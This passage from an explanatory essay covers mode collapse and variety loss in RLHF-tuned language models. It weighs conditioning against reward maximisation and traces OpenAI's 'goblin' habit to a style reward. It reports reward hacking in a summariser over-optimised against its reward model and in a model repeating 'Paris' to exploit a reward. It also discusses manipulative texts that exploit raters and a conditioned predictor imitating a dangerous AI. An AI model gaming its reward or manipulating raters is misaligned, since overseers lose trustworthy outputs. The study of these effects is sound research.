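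One reader had the opposite impression of the two models. text-davinci-002 could write varied imitations of Japanese verse, while text-davinci-003 wrote sentimental verse like that in greeting cards, whatever the instructions. The reader suggested that the measurements did not show this because they covered only the next token. A model's wording can vary at every step even if all its stories end with a wedding. Next-token probabilities are a good measure for random numbers, where one token is the whole answer, but stories and poems have to be compared as complete samples. The researcher had tried to do this with numerical representations of whole texts, but gave up because the representations of similar completions were far apart.

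The correction to janus's post doesn't rule out reinforcement learning as a cause of collapse either. janus also described an OpenAI summariser that reinforcement learning had over-optimised against its reward model. The summariser wrote almost every summary from the same template, with recurring misspellings such as "postponees".

### Steiner's case for conditioning

In *Take 13: RLHF bad, conditioning good*, Charlie Steiner argued that conditioning avoids several faults of reward maximisation. The method he had in mind labels texts rather than filtering them. People rate a collection of texts, and the developer puts each rating at the front of its text, trains the model on the result, and then prompts it with a high rating. If the model learns perfectly, it produces the same distribution as one trained only on texts with that rating.

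Steiner first argues that conditioning should preserve more variety than RLHF, which matters when a user wants to look through several suggestions. He describes RLHF as training something like an agent that steers the text towards favoured outcomes and eliminates variation that might affect the score. Conditioning is meant to reproduce all the texts that earned the rating, in their usual proportions.

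His second argument is that conditioning exploits raters' mistakes less, because a developer can ask for a high score that people regularly achieve instead of the highest possible score. If one text in ten reaches the chosen score, conditioning multiplies the probability of any text by at most ten. A manipulative text with a starting probability of one in a million can't rise above one in 100,000, however highly raters score it. A perfect reward maximiser would produce only that text if it had the highest score.

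Steiner conceded that conditioning is harder for the model to learn, so performance tends to be worse. The protection also weakens as the developer asks for more extreme scores. He was unsure how much the method would help with an AI that acts in the world, because a variety of plans seems less useful than a variety of texts.

In the replies, one reader used text-davinci-002 to challenge the claim about variety. It was the closest existing example of a language model trained to imitate highly rated samples, and its outputs had so little variety that everyone blamed RLHF. If Steiner were right, text-davinci-002 should have been clearly more varied than text-davinci-003. The reader also asked why reinforcement learning should produce agents when imitating highly capable behaviour does not.

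Steiner suggested that fine-tuning on ratings of a model's own outputs might have amounted to a step of reinforcement learning. The REINFORCE identity supports his suggestion for the first small step. But the feedback that favours the leading answer comes from repeatedly sampling the model as it changes, and FeedME, as OpenAI describes it, trained on samples that other models had already written. The reader thought that too much fine-tuning, or some technical detail of it, was a more likely cause. This fits the evidence from mathematics, where Havrilla and colleagues reduced coverage by training for longer on the same human solutions. OpenAI may have had a reason to overtrain, because the InstructGPT researchers found that human raters preferred models that had overfitted.

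Steiner knew of no one who had checked for mode collapse in models trained with rating labels. Havrilla and colleagues later came close with return-conditioned training, but their model apparently never learned the labels, so their result is weak evidence about what happens when Steiner's proposal works.

### A distribution or a policy

Korbak and colleagues attribute the problem to treating a language model as a policy. A policy should choose the best action, whereas a generative model should capture a range of possible texts. They argue that neither better exploration nor a perfect reward would solve the problem. Even if one text were the best, they wouldn't want a model that produced only that one.

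Korbak's forum version of the paper, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, includes an example from Khalifa and colleagues. They rewarded a model for texts that mentioned Paris at least once and gave no extra reward for further mentions. The model learned to repeat "Paris" as often as possible. Conditioning the base model on mentioning Paris would have produced its ordinary sentences about Paris, so the yes-or-no test did not require the repetition.

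One reader of the forum post replied that the best action usually isn't random, so developers should often aim for a model with no randomness. If they want ten different answers, the reader argued, they should reward variety directly. The reader considered staying close to web text a shortcut, useful mainly for keeping the policy from changing faster than the reward model could keep up. A similar defence of text-davinci-002 is that a model that assigns a claim 80% probability should always answer "Probably", rather than "Yes" 80% of the time and "No" the rest.

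Another reader disagreed, arguing that good feedback may never be available for goals such as telling the truth, and that staying close to existing data then limits how far a model can exploit bad feedback. The KL penalty also has a principled purpose if the aim is a model that predicts the world well, because it lets the developer interpret the feedback as selecting one conditional distribution of the original predictor. Korbak thought the disagreement depended on whether one wants a decision-maker or a model of a distribution over texts.

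Evan Hubinger and colleagues developed the predictor view in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). They treat a pretrained language model as a predictor of text, and prompts and fine-tuning as ways to condition it. They call the claim that RLHF also works this way the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, and leave open whether it is true. Relying on it for safety requires that the fine-tuned model still be a predictor and that the condition selected by training be safe. For example, a predictor conditioned on extremely capable work might predict what a dangerous AI would write.

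One objection to the first requirement is that a process may behave like conditioning in the limit but not during training. Korbak's equivalence concerns the best possible model under the penalised objective, while a developer deploys whatever model training has reached. The two can differ greatly. For example, Khalifa and colleagues' penalised run collapsed to two sentences despite its calibrated target. The reader who challenged Steiner pointed out that the same objection applies to his claim that RLHF seeks the highest available score, since training may not reach that point either.

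A third reader of Korbak's post observed that developers change their models so little that many methods can work. Well-tuned PPO may not need a KL penalty, because it already limits each change. But that limit is relative to the latest model, not the base model, so many small changes can still add up to a large one.

More recently, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* has argued that the target itself tends to have little variety when the penalty is weak and all correct answers earn equal rewards, both common choices. Low variety is compatible with calibration to the posterior. If A and B are both correct and the base model makes A 1,000 times as likely as B, so does the target, and nearly identical answers would then be the correct result of conditioning.

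### Goblins in OpenAI's models

A developer can trace a habit much further than outsiders can. In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI investigated why its models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and similar creatures. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%. By GPT-5.4, the mentions were concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality. That setting produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so the word was about 78 times as frequent there as in other responses.

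OpenAI compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained the creature words with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to be higher for outputs with the creature words. This reward applied only when the Nerdy instruction was present, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the instruction as with it.

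OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which training rewards playful answers, some of which mention goblins, so the model mentions goblins more often. Developers then reuse some of its outputs as fine-tuning data, which strengthens the tendency. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin".

Conditioning predicts some of this growth, because the selection favoured the word. If a creature word makes an answer 1.2 times as likely to be selected in every round, ten rounds of perfect conditioning multiply the word's odds by about six. But conditioning each prompt on its own reward doesn't predict the spread to responses without the Nerdy instruction. Reusing outputs could contribute to that spread if developers removed the instruction before fine-tuning, as Azarbal and colleagues did with theirs, but OpenAI doesn't report whether this happened.

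The evidence that the reward originally caused the habit is good. The evidence that reused outputs amplified it is weaker, because OpenAI reports no run that kept the reward but removed the reused outputs. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy personality. But its training began before OpenAI found the cause, so the increase could have come from the reward, the fine-tuning data, or both. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data, and the effects of those two changes would also be hard to separate.

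### What a finished model can reveal

To test the conditioning account, an observer needs to calculate the posterior or sample from it. Little of the necessary information is available in either case:

| Information needed | text-davinci-002 | Goblin mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | code-davinci-002, which OpenAI later withdrew | Not public |
| Source of the training answers | People and a mix of earlier models, in unknown proportions | Includes reused model outputs, in an unknown proportion |
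| Test | A human rating of 7 out of 7 | Several rewards, including one for the Nerdy style |
| Number of rounds | Unknown | Unknown |

Repeated sampling can show that a finished model gives narrow answers to a prompt, and comparison with the right base model can show that the answers have narrowed. But if a model answers 97 half the time, sampling can't show whether raters preferred that number, it came from an earlier model, or long training amplified a small chance pattern in the data, because these causes can produce the same probabilities. One reader of janus's correction proposed training several models with different methods on known data, since further prompting of OpenAI's models couldn't reveal what they had learned from.
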